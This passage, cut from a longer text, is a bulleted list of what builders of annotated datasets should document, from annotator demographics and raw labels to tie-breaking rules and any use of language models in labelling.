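- the exact question that annotators answered, the list of values with definitions, and whether they could choose more than one value or none;
- how many people labelled each passage, how the builder recruited them, and which countries, languages and backgrounds they came from. Pistilli and colleagues did this, which is how readers can tell that no annotator was based in Turkey or Singapore;
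- every annotator's original labels, under an anonymous identifier, including any from before a discussion. If the labels could reveal who someone is, the builder can restrict access, as Epstein and colleagues did by sharing their data with researchers case by case;
- agreement for each value, with how common that value was, and how often annotators agreed with themselves if they labelled anything twice;
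- the rule for combining labels, including what happened to ties. In the hate speech data that Belay and colleagues used, a two-to-two tie counted as hate in several of the languages, which a user could easily mistake for a majority verdict;
- any part that language models played in choosing, writing or labelling the texts, with the model's version, the prompt and its most common confusions.
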